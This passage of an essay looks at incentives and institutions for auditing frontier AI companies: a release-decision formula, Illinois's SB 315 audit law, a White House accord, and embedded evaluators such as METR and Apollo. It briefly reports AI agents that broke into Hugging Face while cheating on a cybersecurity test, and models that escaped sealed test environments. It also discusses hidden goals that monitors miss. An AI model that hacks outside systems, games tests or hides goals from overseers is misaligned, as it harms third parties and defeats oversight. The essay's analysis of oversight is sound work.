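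The most hopeful reply is that the incidents of 2026 gave AI companies a direct stake in audits that work. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat in a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's models got into outside organizations' systems during tests that should have been sealed off from the internet. John Strand, who owns a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that rogue models are a real business risk, which companies forget when they treat oversight as an obstacle to innovation.

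OpenAI also seems willing to pay for interpretability. It has brought in researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, to analyse what happens inside its models during training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's plans, mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An AI company wouldn't consider paying that much if it wanted interpretability only to make its system cards look better.

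But a company can have a stake in avoiding incidents without having one in finding every flaw. It could sensibly respond to the Hugging Face attack by building better-sealed test environments and watching its agents more closely, neither of which requires knowing what a model's activations mean.

The company's stake is also smaller than everyone else's. A simple version of its decision is to release the model if

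r × L < D

where r is the risk that remains after the audit, L is what a serious flaw would cost, and D is the cost of delaying the model for further checks. Suppose a delay costs the company $500 million and a serious flaw would cost it $5 billion. It should then release any model with a risk below 10%, which includes both the 3.0% and the 8.5% from the example. If the same flaw would cost everyone, including the company, a total of $50 billion, the limit should be 1%, and neither audit is good enough.

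The same figures also support the hopeful reply. The company's expected loss from each cleared model is about $150 million with the better audit and about $420 million with the worse one. It should therefore be willing to pay up to about $270 million per release for the better audit, which would fund a lot of research. But it can't easily tell which of the two it has bought.

GlaxoSmithKline's purchase of Sirtris showed that a company with a lot of money at stake may still not run the right check. But Pfizer could make Sirtris's compounds itself, test them and publish the results. A rival AI company can't check interpretability findings about Claude in the same way, because it can chat with Claude but can't see its activations.

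### Illinois requires audits

If companies can't be relied on to check themselves, outsiders could do it. Illinois passed the first American law to require independent audits of AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Starting in January 2028, the law, SB 315, will require an annual audit of any company that develops the most advanced models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The state's House of Representatives approved it by 110 votes to 0.

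The law contains several sensible protections. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). Auditors must also have technical expertise in AI safety (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). That requirement answers a complaint from John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, that nothing in an earlier draft would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor (CNHI, *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). A technology industry group still objected that the law would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations".

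The main limitation is the scope of the audit. The law requires each developer to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. According to DLA Piper (2026), the audit covers compliance with the part of the law about these frameworks. Skadden describes a broader scope, covering compliance with the law's obligations and the developer's internal controls for meeting them. On either reading, an auditor could confirm that a company had run all the interpretability tests it promised without checking whether those tests can find a hidden goal. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that a laboratory kept good records of an experiment without checking whether it used the right antibody.

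The public will also see less of AI audits than it does of drug trials. The developer has to publish only a high-level summary of the audit, within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The bill also exempts some information from the state's Freedom of Information Act, according to the summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Turner and colleagues got many of the FDA's antidepressant reviews through the federal Freedom of Information Act. Depending on what Illinois exempts, researchers may be unable to make the same comparison for AI audits.

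### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, and prevents them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
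- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The third layer could matter a great deal because it checks that the controls work, not just that they exist. But the accord is voluntary. It doesn't name an auditor or a testing method, and it leaves the companies to develop standards together. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the approach "self-policing".

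The federal government's separate scheme for reviewing advanced models before release is also voluntary. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials had finished the rules on time but wouldn't say whether they would publish them. Critics quoted in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) compare the present arrangement to letting drug companies sell medicines without regulatory clearance.

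### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company but for someone else. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for them. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, notes that outsiders have usually seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development, so no test of a final version could have caught it.

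Anthropic has gone furthest in letting outsiders check its work. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its findings. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, says the six researchers have company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't block METR's reports. It can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, but METR can say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

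This arrangement is much better than what Amgen's scientists accepted when they signed agreements not to contradict the original authors in public, but it is still small. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit an AI company of this size. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, but Krell points out that bank inspectors work in bigger teams and follow procedures established over decades.

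Other evaluators have less freedom or more reason to soften their criticism. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News. Accenture, a consulting company, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which will pay it directly for its evaluation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, some evaluators have called in an open letter for anyone embedded in an AI company to have no other major business with it. Their argument is persuasive, because a consultancy that hopes to earn far more from a partnership than from an audit has an incentive to please the company it audits.

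OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's plan. In October the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the evaluator Transluce. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

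METR's first assignment at OpenAI may be the most informative of all these checks. METR will look for bad behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including problems that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. The results could give a rough estimate of how much those tests and monitors miss. Suppose METR finds 15 problems, and OpenAI had already found 10 of them. If the 15 are a fair sample of all the problems in the run, OpenAI's methods catch about two-thirds of the problems.

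The problems METR finds probably won't be a fair sample. METR is likely to find the more obvious ones, which OpenAI is also more likely to have found, so the true share of problems OpenAI found would be lower. A hidden goal that neither group could detect wouldn't appear in the calculation at all.
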